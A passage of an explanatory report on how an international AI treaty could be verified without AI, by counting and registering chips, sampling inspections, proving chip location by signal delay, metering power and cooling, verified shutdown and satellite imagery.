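# AI treaty obligations that can be checked by counting compute and using chip mechanisms

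## What does it mean to check an AI treaty without using AI?

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states to limit how they, and the companies on their territory, build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Verification is how each state would check whether the others are complying. Researchers have proposed many verification methods, from having inspectors count processors to testing what a finished AI model can do. These methods differ greatly in how much an inspector must understand about AI, and in whether the inspector would need an advanced AI system.

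A present-day AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. During training, computers repeatedly run the model on enormous quantities of data, compare its output with a target and adjust the weights to bring the two closer. Inference means running the finished model to produce output, as when a chatbot answers a question. Both consist mostly of the same simple arithmetic, and developers run both on AI chips, which are processors built for that arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. The chips sit in data centers, which supply electricity, cooling and the fast network links that let thousands of chips work on one model.

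"Compute" is the everyday word for both the work computers do and their capacity to do it. The work is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication, so a training run's size can be given as its total FLOP. Capacity is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is how fast a chip or a whole data center can work. An Nvidia H100, the standard of comparison in much of the treaty literature, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) at a precision common in training. A thousand H100s at full rated speed would perform 10^24 FLOP in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. Real training runs reach only part of the rated speed, so they take longer.

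### Why a treaty needs checking

Two rival states might both prefer a slower pace of AI development to a race. Yet each might do best by racing in secret while the other holds back, and each fears being the one that held back. This prisoner's dilemma can prevent a deal that both sides want. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that good verification can turn such deadlocks into workable compromises. Its precedent is the late Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

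A check is worth having if it makes cheating too risky, even if it doesn't catch every breach. If inspectors would probably notice a secret training run before it finished, the cheater risks losing the whole agreement for a partly trained model. A state can gather some of the evidence without the other side's help, through satellite images or espionage. The rest requires cooperation between a verifier, who weighs the evidence, and an inspected party, who tries to show that it complies. In a treaty between equals, each state is both verifier and inspected party.

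As of early December 2026, no treaty limiting AI training or AI chips is in force. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced in September that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI risks and a channel for AI incidents. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported in November that they had also agreed on the principle that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The EU, the United States and China have domestic rules or initiatives, but these rely on audits and developers' self-reports, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists.

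### Why compute is easier to check than behavior

The people who propose AI treaties worry mostly about what AI models might do, but this is hard to verify by inspecting the models themselves. Nobody wrote the weights by hand, and they come with no explanation. Interpretability researchers try to work out from a model's internals how it arrives at its output, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board judged their techniques inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to another party. The Board added that developers themselves find many properties of their own models hard to verify. A verifier can also test a model from the outside, but a test only shows what the model did on that test. The verifier still has to infer whether the model could do worse things under a different prompt or with more training.

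The board's case for monitoring compute starts with how much of it developers need. The compute used to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, and nobody builds such a model without a great deal of it. That much hardware sits in large clusters, which makes it easier to monitor than data or algorithms. A state can also withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms can be copied across a border in seconds. Chips are countable units with known speeds and memory sizes, so two inspectors who disagree can count again. Few firms are involved, and one of them, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

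Compute does not measure danger. In its March 2026 *Summary* of verification methods, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, describes training compute as a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. A model trained with better methods can outperform one trained with more compute. A treaty that limits compute therefore limits something slightly different from what its drafters care about, a mismatch they accept because compute is a quantity that rivals can agree on.

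### The test: what must the verifier know or possess?

Treaty obligations can be sorted by what the verifier must know or possess to reach a finding. For example, a treaty might apply three rules to one data center.

Under one rule, the site may hold no more than 1,000 AI chips. Inspectors count the chips and compare their serial numbers with a register. This is a **measurement check**, which requires counting, metering or arithmetic but no skill in AI or machine learning. The inspectors need only some instruction in what the chips look like.

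Suppose the treaty lets the site run finished models but forbids it to train new ones. Counting chips does not help, because most chips that run AI models can also train them. The verifier might ask the operator to log what the chips do and then rerun part of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, or might check power draw and network traffic for signs of training. Both methods are **workload checks**. They need machine-learning expertise, because someone on the inspection team must know how training works and how an operator might disguise it, but they do not need a frontier model.

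A treaty could also ban any model on the site that can help a novice make a biological weapon. The verifier would then have to choose the tests, decide whether the model showed its full ability on them, and decide how much assistance counts as help. This is a **capability judgment**, a finding about what a trained model can do or, in some treaty clauses, what a piece of research is for. Two competent teams could examine the same model and reach different answers. MIRI calls the science of such evaluations early-stage and says that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

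MIRI's account reflects the same division. It discusses three goals for a verification system: tracking where chips are, verifying that known chips are not doing large-scale training, and certifying evaluations of models. But which group an obligation belongs to depends on its wording. The UN board lists compliance with safety-testing protocols among the things outsiders could verify now or soon. Checking whether a developer ran the agreed tests is a matter of records, but interpreting the results requires a judgment about the model's capabilities. A clause that mentions "safety testing" may require either or both.

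AI can also help with a check that does not need it. MIRI suggests that AI-based tools might classify workloads or carry out evaluations without revealing the inspected party's secrets to a human inspector, but human specialists could still do a workload check themselves. A check that needs a frontier model would make a treaty meant to hold back advanced AI depend on advanced AI. A state without a leading AI company would also have to borrow the model, perhaps from the state it is inspecting, and both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with it.

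### Access and maturity are separate questions

A state may reject a check that needs no AI because the check requires too much access. Counting chips by hand is about as simple as verification gets, but it requires letting a rival's inspectors into the building. Satellite photography, also a measurement check, requires no permission. The UN board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which even basic facts such as a data center's location or capacity might reveal strategically sensitive information. So states will not necessarily accept the technically easiest obligations first.

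A check that doesn't need AI may still need equipment that nobody has built. One proposal would locate a chip by having it exchange signals with several servers and timing the replies, which limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light. The calculation is simple, but the chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, and MIRI warns that the security of current chips would not stop a well-funded attacker from extracting the key and faking the location. The UN board found that expert estimates for mechanisms built into the hardware ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. In-person inspections, by contrast, could begin almost immediately.

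These distinctions help make sense of an apparent disagreement in the literature. The 2026 AI Frontiers essay *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide by working alongside the staff of AI companies and data centers, questioning them and examining the hardware by hand. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data center computations as not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

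The two works assume very different inspections. The essay assumes inspectors have deep access to hardware, research projects and people. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions for the verifier. In their scenario, developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of compute can achieve. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work in detail. Under those conditions an inspector cannot simply watch the engineers work, so the verifier needs equipment that can confirm what a computation did without exposing its contents. Most of the five years goes into building and installing this equipment. If states opened their data centers to inspectors, much of that wait would disappear,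 though the inspectors would still need to be able to recognize a training run. Neither work can settle how much access states will allow, which is a political question.

### Where existing proposals draw the line

Most treaty proposals that rely on compute use a compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP or hardware capacity above which a rule applies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that four set specific thresholds: a plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues for a "pause button", a draft treaty from MIRI, a policy plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and an essay by Anthony Aguirre. The other four focus on verification methods and don't specify a number.

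| Proposal | Ban on training above | License or monitoring for training above | Ban on hardware faster than | License or monitoring for hardware above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100 chips |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
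| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The proposed bans on training apply above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. That gap is about ten doublings, or some five years of frontier development at the growth rate in the UN brief. The proposals use the same kind of rule but differ widely on where AI becomes too dangerous to build. A verifier can check compliance with any of these thresholds without judging which is right.

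A limit on a facility's computing speed gives inspectors time to notice a run before it exceeds the limit on total compute. Miotti and colleagues would ban any facility with more computing power than 10,000 H100s, at about 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, and Aguirre would ban any with more than 100,000. A facility exactly at the limit in the Miotti plan would need 10^8 seconds, about three years, to reach the forbidden total of 10^27 FLOP. A facility at Aguirre's limit would need just under four months. The lower the speed limit, the more time inspectors have, provided that nobody joins several facilities together.

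Two of the proposals also cover post-training, the further training of an existing model, and the sorting test puts them in different groups. MIRI's draft sets a numerical limit, banning post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues require a license for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, without giving a FLOP figure. Although their plan's other thresholds are all numerical, this rule requires someone to judge whether the modified model can do more than the old one.

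The threshold of 16 H100 chips in MIRI's draft is the lowest hardware threshold of the four, and it triggers monitoring, not a ban. At full rated speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so a cluster too small to be monitored could break the training ban only very slowly. However, it could pass 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the draft would require training to be monitored, in about a week. Sixteen H100s fit into two standard servers. A verifier needs no knowledge of AI to check such a threshold, but must know where very small groups of chips are.

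## How can inspectors count AI chips and confirm where they are?

A verifier looking for groups as small as 16 chips needs to know where nearly every AI chip is. Satellite images and electricity records can help find data centers, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect secret ones to be hard to detect. They also note that advances in splitting a training run over many sites make any single site matter less. They therefore recommend concentrating on the chips themselves, which all come from a small number of factories.

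The verifier's main tool is a chip balance, which works like a shop's stocktaking. For each state, inspectors work out how many chips should be there:

*chips at the start + chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips destroyed = expected stock*

Inspectors subtract the number of chips they have confirmed at declared sites from the number that factories made. The unexplained remainder is the number of chips that nobody can account for. Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for plutonium, but some plutonium sticks in pipes and every weighing has some error. Because chips are whole objects with serial numbers, their remainder should be close to zero if the records are accurate and complete.

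### Production records at the factories

The Taiwanese company TSMC prints the circuits of AI chips on silicon wafers using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. After the wafers are cut into processors, a packaging plant mounts each processor next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep it running. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make this memory. TSMC also dominates packaging, and no other supplier matches its scale or yield.

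Companies at each stage keep their own records, so inspectors can check one company's figures against another's. An H100, for example, carries five memory stacks. Suppose the memory makers have delivered five million stacks for H100s, and the packaging plant reports 900,000 finished chips, which account for 4.5 million stacks. Inspectors can visit to see whether the other 500,000, enough for 100,000 chips, are faulty or in a warehouse. To hide 100,000 finished chips, the plant would need a memory company, with its headquarters in another country, to falsify its records as well.

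Tracking chips after they leave the factory takes more work. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the traditional method, in which employees watched a production run, traveled with the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This method is expensive, open to abuse and hard to use for millions of chips. A treaty would more likely rely on serial numbers, with inspectors opening only some of the crates.

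Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the verifier track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. They consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because the plant would be so large and complex. They do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's tracking. Foreign inspectors would also need access to China's own chip factories, because a count that omitted them would be of little use.

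A factory can also report its chip count accurately but misidentify the buyer. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. An accurate count at the factory would not have exposed this, because it would not have shown who was really buying the chips.

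### A registry of serial numbers

The verifier needs a registry that tracks each chip after its first sale. Each entry would list the chip's serial number, model, owner and address. The sender and the receiver would both confirm every transfer.

In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explained that chip designers often do not sell directly to the final user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each transaction is an opportunity to divert it. A registry doesn't prevent diversion, but it identifies the last party that signed for the chip, and the treaty can hold that party responsible.

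The treaty must also define which chips belong in the registry. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze only AI accelerators, leaving out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. They don't settle whether a state could use those excluded chips to break a treaty. Registering them all would not be realistic because homes and offices contain an enormous number of devices that use them.

Chips sold before the treaty took effect were not registered when they left the factory, so states would have to declare them when joining. Inspectors would then have to check whether the declared chips are where the state says and whether the declaration is complete.

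### Inspecting the declared stock

Inspectors can test whether the listed chips exist by checking a random sample. Suppose a state declares a million chips and 1 percent are missing. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. A sample of 300 would work about as well for ten million chips if 1 percent were missing.

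Inspectors have to check more chips to detect a smaller gap. For 95 percent confidence, the number of checks is roughly three divided by the missing share, so a gap of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 checks. In a fleet of a million, that gap is 1,000 chips, more than sixty times the 16-chip threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. If only 16 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 170,000 for the same confidence. Sampling can therefore catch large-scale cheating with few checks, but a sample that small will usually miss the removal of a couple of servers.

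The calculation also assumes that inspectors draw their sample from the whole fleet. Suppose the state has 50 sites and has taken all the missing chips from one of them. Inspectors who visit five sites have only a one-in-ten chance of choosing the right one, however many chips they check there. They also have to check that the chips are real, since an operator could stick the right label on an empty case. They could ask the operator to switch the chip on, read its electronic identity and time it on a standard calculation.

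An operator might also move chips from a site that inspectors have just left to one they are about to visit. To address this, Scher and Thiergart's low-tech option has inspectors count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to ensure that declared chips do not leave. Inspectors can also close each cabinet with a numbered seal that breaks if someone opens it. On later visits they can review the footage, check the seals and recount only the cabinets that someone has opened. A site with 100,000 chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks has about 1,400 racks, which a small team could walk past in a day.

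Operators will have to open some cabinets to replace failed chips. Each replacement needs a registry entry and evidence that the old chip was returned to the manufacturer or destroyed. A few honest mistakes are inevitable in a fleet of a million chips, so one missing chip cannot count as proof of a violation. The treaty would have to state how many unexplained gaps justify a full count.

If inspectors ask for 300 chips and see all 300, they have good evidence that the declared chips exist, but they have learned nothing about any chips the state left off its list. To check for those, they must go back to the balance.

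### How large is the unexplained remainder today?

Public data allow a rough chip balance, though nobody has yet drawn one up using inspectors' powers. Koopmanschap and Barten use a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, based on figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

| What the public data show | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million | 78% |
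| Attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, including small known companies and unknown ones | 3.36 million | 17% |

Epoch AI has also used permits, company documents and satellite images to catalog large data centers. The facilities it identified hold about three million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15 percent, while public sources reveal the owners of nearly 80 percent. The catalog covers only large, visible facilities, so a more thorough search would presumably locate more chips.

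Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips in the last two rows, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They use that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is generous, since all the missing chips would have to be in one place. But if each were as fast as an H100, a million chips running at full rated speed could perform 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, in about 17 minutes, and 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed limits, in about twelve days. A balance that explains 95 percent of the world's chips is therefore not nearly good enough for any of these treaties.

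Inspectors should be able to count chips much more accurately than outside researchers, because they could read sales ledgers and shipping records and visit the buyers. They would also have to be strict about units. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the 20.2 million simply as chips, whereas much of the literature converts different models into H100-equivalents. One of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so a total in H100-equivalents can be far larger than the number of physical chips. Inspectors need the physical count to look for missing serial numbers and the converted count to check compliance with a limit on computing power. The registry can provide both if it records each chip's model.

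Smuggling is one way chips drop out of the records. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 into the country in 2024 and 2025. She compares their computing power to that of one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. If her estimate and Epoch AI's figures use the same units, the smuggled chips are about 2 percent of Epoch AI's world total.

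The true number could be quite different. Feldgoise told Tavenner that indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, have built statistical models on those cases to estimate the total. The models require an assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected, and Feldgoise gave 50 percent and 90 percent as possibilities. The same known cases would imply a total five times larger at 90 percent than at 50 percent.

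Kondi (2026) looked for the routes in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. *Covert Compute*, the resulting report, was produced for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. Its evidence includes purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also traces the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under scrutiny in the United States.

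These losses occurred under export controls, which are harder to verify than a treaty would be. China never agreed to the American rules and has no duty to let anyone count the chips that arrive. A treaty would at least give inspectors the right to look for them. But the smugglers were private networks, and a government that wanted to break a treaty would have far more resources for hiding chips.

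### Proving location by signal delay

Inspectors cannot visit every site, and some states may refuse to admit them. A verifier could instead have a chip exchange signals with a server at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its stored secret key and sends the result back. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the registry to confirm which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance.

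Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server within one millisecond of the server's request, the signal has covered at most about 200 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than about 100 kilometers away. Radio signals are faster, traveling at nearly the full speed of light, so a cautious verifier would allow for 150 kilometers. With several servers in different places, the verifier can draw a circle around each, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

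A fast reply to a server proves that a chip is nearby, because no operator can make a distant chip reply faster than the speed of light allows. A slow reply could come from a chip abroad or from a nearby one with a poor connection, since indirect cable routes, network equipment and the chip's own processing all add delay. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server over fiber. Inspectors could therefore distinguish it from a chip that had stayed in Singapore and normally replied in one millisecond.

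Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that GPS does not work inside data centers. GPS is also easier to fake than signal delay. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, accepts that signal delay is much less precise than GPS but finds it precise enough for enforcing export controls. The paper recommends combining signal delay with a central chip registry, and estimates that a software-only system could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

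The secret key is the weakest part, as MIRI warned. An attacker who extracted it could load it onto an ordinary computer near the server, and that computer would answer on time while the real chip worked somewhere else. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by measurable features of its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype recognized individual chips with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. For use in a treaty, the method would have to distinguish among millions of chips and resist attempts to imitate another chip's fingerprint.

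The servers have to be trustworthy too. To confirm a chip's location to within 100 kilometers, the verifier needs a server within that distance of it. Under a treaty between the United States and China, each side would therefore rely on servers in the other's territory, which someone would have to guard against tampering. The chip must also be switched on and connected. If it stops responding, the verifier cannot tell whether it has broken down, lost its connection or left the country, so the treaty would need a rule for such cases, such as an inspection within a few days.

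The method's imprecision limits its use in a treaty. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it cannot reliably distinguish between neighboring data centers. That may be enough for export controls, where the main question is whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country, but it can be too coarse near a border. Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, for example, are less than 20 miles apart. A treaty that limits the number of chips in each building would require greater precision, because an operator could move chips from a declared site to a secret one across town and their replies would look much the same.

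Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in this imprecision. A state that does not want to reveal exactly where its data centers are might accept a check that discloses only their general area and doesn't require anyone to enter the building. They suggest putting the mechanism in new chips or in a second processor installed beside existing ones. The second option matters because millions of chips would already be in use when a treaty began.

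### Signals or inspectors?

CSET's October 2026 study *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared six ways of locating exported chips: signal delay, physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software, GPS, and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to. The team assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

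The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and signal delay. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any scenario. Feldgoise still considers inspections a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result, and says that signal delay has serious limitations. The responsible US agency, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, could use the signals to generate leads and send staff to investigate them.

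The cost result does not apply directly to a treaty, because CSET was studying smugglers. An enforcement agency can do a lot of good by making smuggling more expensive, even if it misses many chips. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a state with ample resources, which might well pay to extract keys from thousands of chips. The cheaper signal-delay check would then miss the deception. Physical inspection costs more per chip, but it does not depend on a secret kept in the inspected party's own building. Inspection is therefore the primary check for a near-term treaty and signal delay the supplement, the reverse of CSET's ranking for export controls.

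Neither method shows who is using a chip. A company in one country can rent chips in another over the internet, and the chips never move. A treaty that limits what each state's developers may do would need separate rules for remote access.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking software

The United States may soon require some of these checks by law. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department set rules for keeping track of advanced AI chips after export, by location or through inventory checks, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. It was not yet law in early December 2026, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott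 Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on December 3. Faisal wrote that this was the last approval the sponsors needed and expected the text of the defense package within days.

The Act's effect would depend on which method the Commerce Department chose. The bill's options are facility inspections, company statements about where their chips are, and signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Company statements are much weaker evidence than the other two, because a company that has diverted chips has a reason to lie.

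Even the inspections might be weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a reader without legal training, Rehman (2026) notes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 refers only to "periodic" audits. Companies that know when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand, so Rehman argues for random or very short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspections. The sampling arithmetic also works only if the inspected party cannot arrange in advance what inspectors will find.

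Rehman also objects that the bill would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. According to Avellar's guide, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, the work takes about a year. The guide considers only checks that governments could introduce in roughly that time.

Chip companies have disagreed in public about whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, but had never put this in writing. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that passing the measure as part of the defense bill has prevented a proper debate.

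Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for American government audits. The software combines readings from the servers with the delay of their signals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia said it would also continue to check customers' sites in person after delivery.

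The software covers more than 100,000 chips, or about half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's figures if both totals count physical chips. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had given no start date for the requirement and had not said what would happen to companies that refused. The software relies on signed reports, which Nvidia supports only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so a verifier would still have to visit sites to check the H100 and other older models.

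China has already objected to the idea of tracking features in American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia says publicly that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill of that name, says the bill expressly avoids requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area.

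That assurance comes from American law, and a Chinese government buying the chips would have little reason to rely on it. A treaty could offer more assurance, for example by letting both sides examine the mechanism's design and run the servers jointly. Until they agree on a design, they can use inspectors, seals and cameras, if each is willing to let the other into its data centers.

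## What do electricity and heat reveal about data centers?

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to remove. Inspectors can therefore check a data center by metering the power going in and examining the cooling equipment. At a declared site, they can use the power reading to calculate the maximum number of chips that could be running. People can sometimes detect power use and heat from outside a building, so both can also help in the search for hidden compute, the chips and data centers that a state has not declared.

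### Metering a declared site

To use a meter, inspectors need to know how much power a chip takes. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round figure of 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s, or 1 kilowatt each. But Nvidia rates its standard server with eight H100s at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centers adds 14 percent for networking and other computer equipment, then another 20 to 40 percent for cooling and electrical losses. With these additions, an H100 at full load needs 1.7 to 2 kilowatts, so a site drawing 10 MW could run only 5,000 to 6,000 of them.

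Suppose an operator declares 1,000 H100s and the site draws a steady 4 MW. At 2 kW each, the declared chips account for half of that. The other 2 MW could run another 1,000 chips, so the operator has to show inspectors what else is using it. To estimate the most chips a site could be running, inspectors should assume less power per chip, because operators can slow chips down to save electricity, usually losing less speed than power. Inspectors would have to measure how much power each model draws at its most efficient setting and base the limit on that.

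The conversion from electricity to computing power also changes with each generation of chips. *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI's September 2026 profile of a data center in Nebraska, estimates that the site has the computing power of about 199,000 H100s and 237 MW of electricity for its computers, not counting cooling. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 it will have the computing power of 904,000 H100s on 395 MW. The electricity needed per H100-equivalent would fall from about 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44, so 10 MW would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 8,400. A treaty limit written in megawatts would therefore permit more computing every year unless the parties kept lowering it. At a declared site, inspectors can avoid this problem by looking up the chip models in the registry and converting each one separately.

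Inspectors can estimate how much computing a site has done from the energy it has used, which is its power draw multiplied by time. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, think this would give a reasonable approximation of total FLOP but might reveal only large violations. A site's total energy use doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or running one. A low reading also doesn't show that chips are absent, since they could be switched off.

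The meter has to be trustworthy and cover every supply, including on-site generators. Ordinary electricity meters can measure a whole building, but more detailed monitoring would take more work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding power sensors to existing data centers, but lists finding or designing suitable sensors among the tasks still to do.

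Cooling equipment provides a rough check on the meter. In a satellite image of one building at the Omaha site, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From the number and size of the fans, its model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in a permit for the building implies almost the same capacity. Other estimates have been less exact. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as one based on the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. Inspectors could use this method to spot a meter that missed half of a site's supply, but not one that read 10 percent low. They would also need to know how much of the cooling was in use, because a half-filled building may already have all its towers.

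### Verified shutdown

A treaty can also require an operator to switch chips off. This is the easiest obligation to check, and checking it requires no knowledge of AI. Inspectors record the serial numbers, the operator cuts the power to the racks, and the inspectors lock the switches and seal the cabinets. A meter on the circuits that feed the racks should then read zero. The meter needs to be on those circuits because the lights and fire alarms in a large hall can use as much power as a server. Cameras and repeat visits guard against someone moving the chips elsewhere.

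Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutdown as the fallback for every other check on known chips. They base this part of their scheme on MIRI's draft treaty, which would require operators to power down hardware whenever verification could not give assurance about how it was being used, with continuous checks that it stayed off. If doubts remained, the operator could shut down the whole facility from a single point. Shutdown works equally well whether the treaty's limit is high or low, because a chip without power cannot exceed either.

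Satellites could help between visits, because a data center that is off should not give off heat. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu says its thermal images can capture activity day and night at 3.5-meter resolution, and that a future group of satellites could provide up to 20 passes a day. That resolution is fine enough to pick out a hall, but not to detect one server left running inside it.

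Shutdown is expensive, however. Switching off the Omaha site would idle a facility whose capital cost Epoch AI puts at $9 billion, and would stop any permitted work there. Koopmanschap and Barten expect states to be more willing to join a treaty if other checks let that work continue. Verified shutdown therefore suits chips that no one may use under the treaty, or sites whose operators refuse closer inspection.

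### Recognizing a data center from above

All of this requires inspectors to know where the data center is. To find an undeclared one, they can start with satellite images. Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units with fans on top sit on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, are lined up in rows along its sides. A nearby substation brings in power from the grid, although in some countries, including China, the substation is often inside its own building.

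The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what such images show at two large data centers. One was under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that parts of the foundations were missing. The other was Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but photographs from an airplane showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

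In both cases the analysts already knew where to look. The Federation concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for following construction than for finding unknown data centers, since a finished building changes little. It studied mainly sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that smaller ones may be inside existing buildings and lack the usual features. Under a treaty, such images could be useful for checking a state's declared construction plans and detecting undeclared construction.

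### How detection changes with size

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated what a data center would look like at three sizes, using cooling manufacturers' designs and American statistics on commercial buildings. They assumed that nobody is trying to hide the site.

| Computing power | Electricity | Cooling equipment | What else uses similar equipment or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Much larger buildings; smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
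| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
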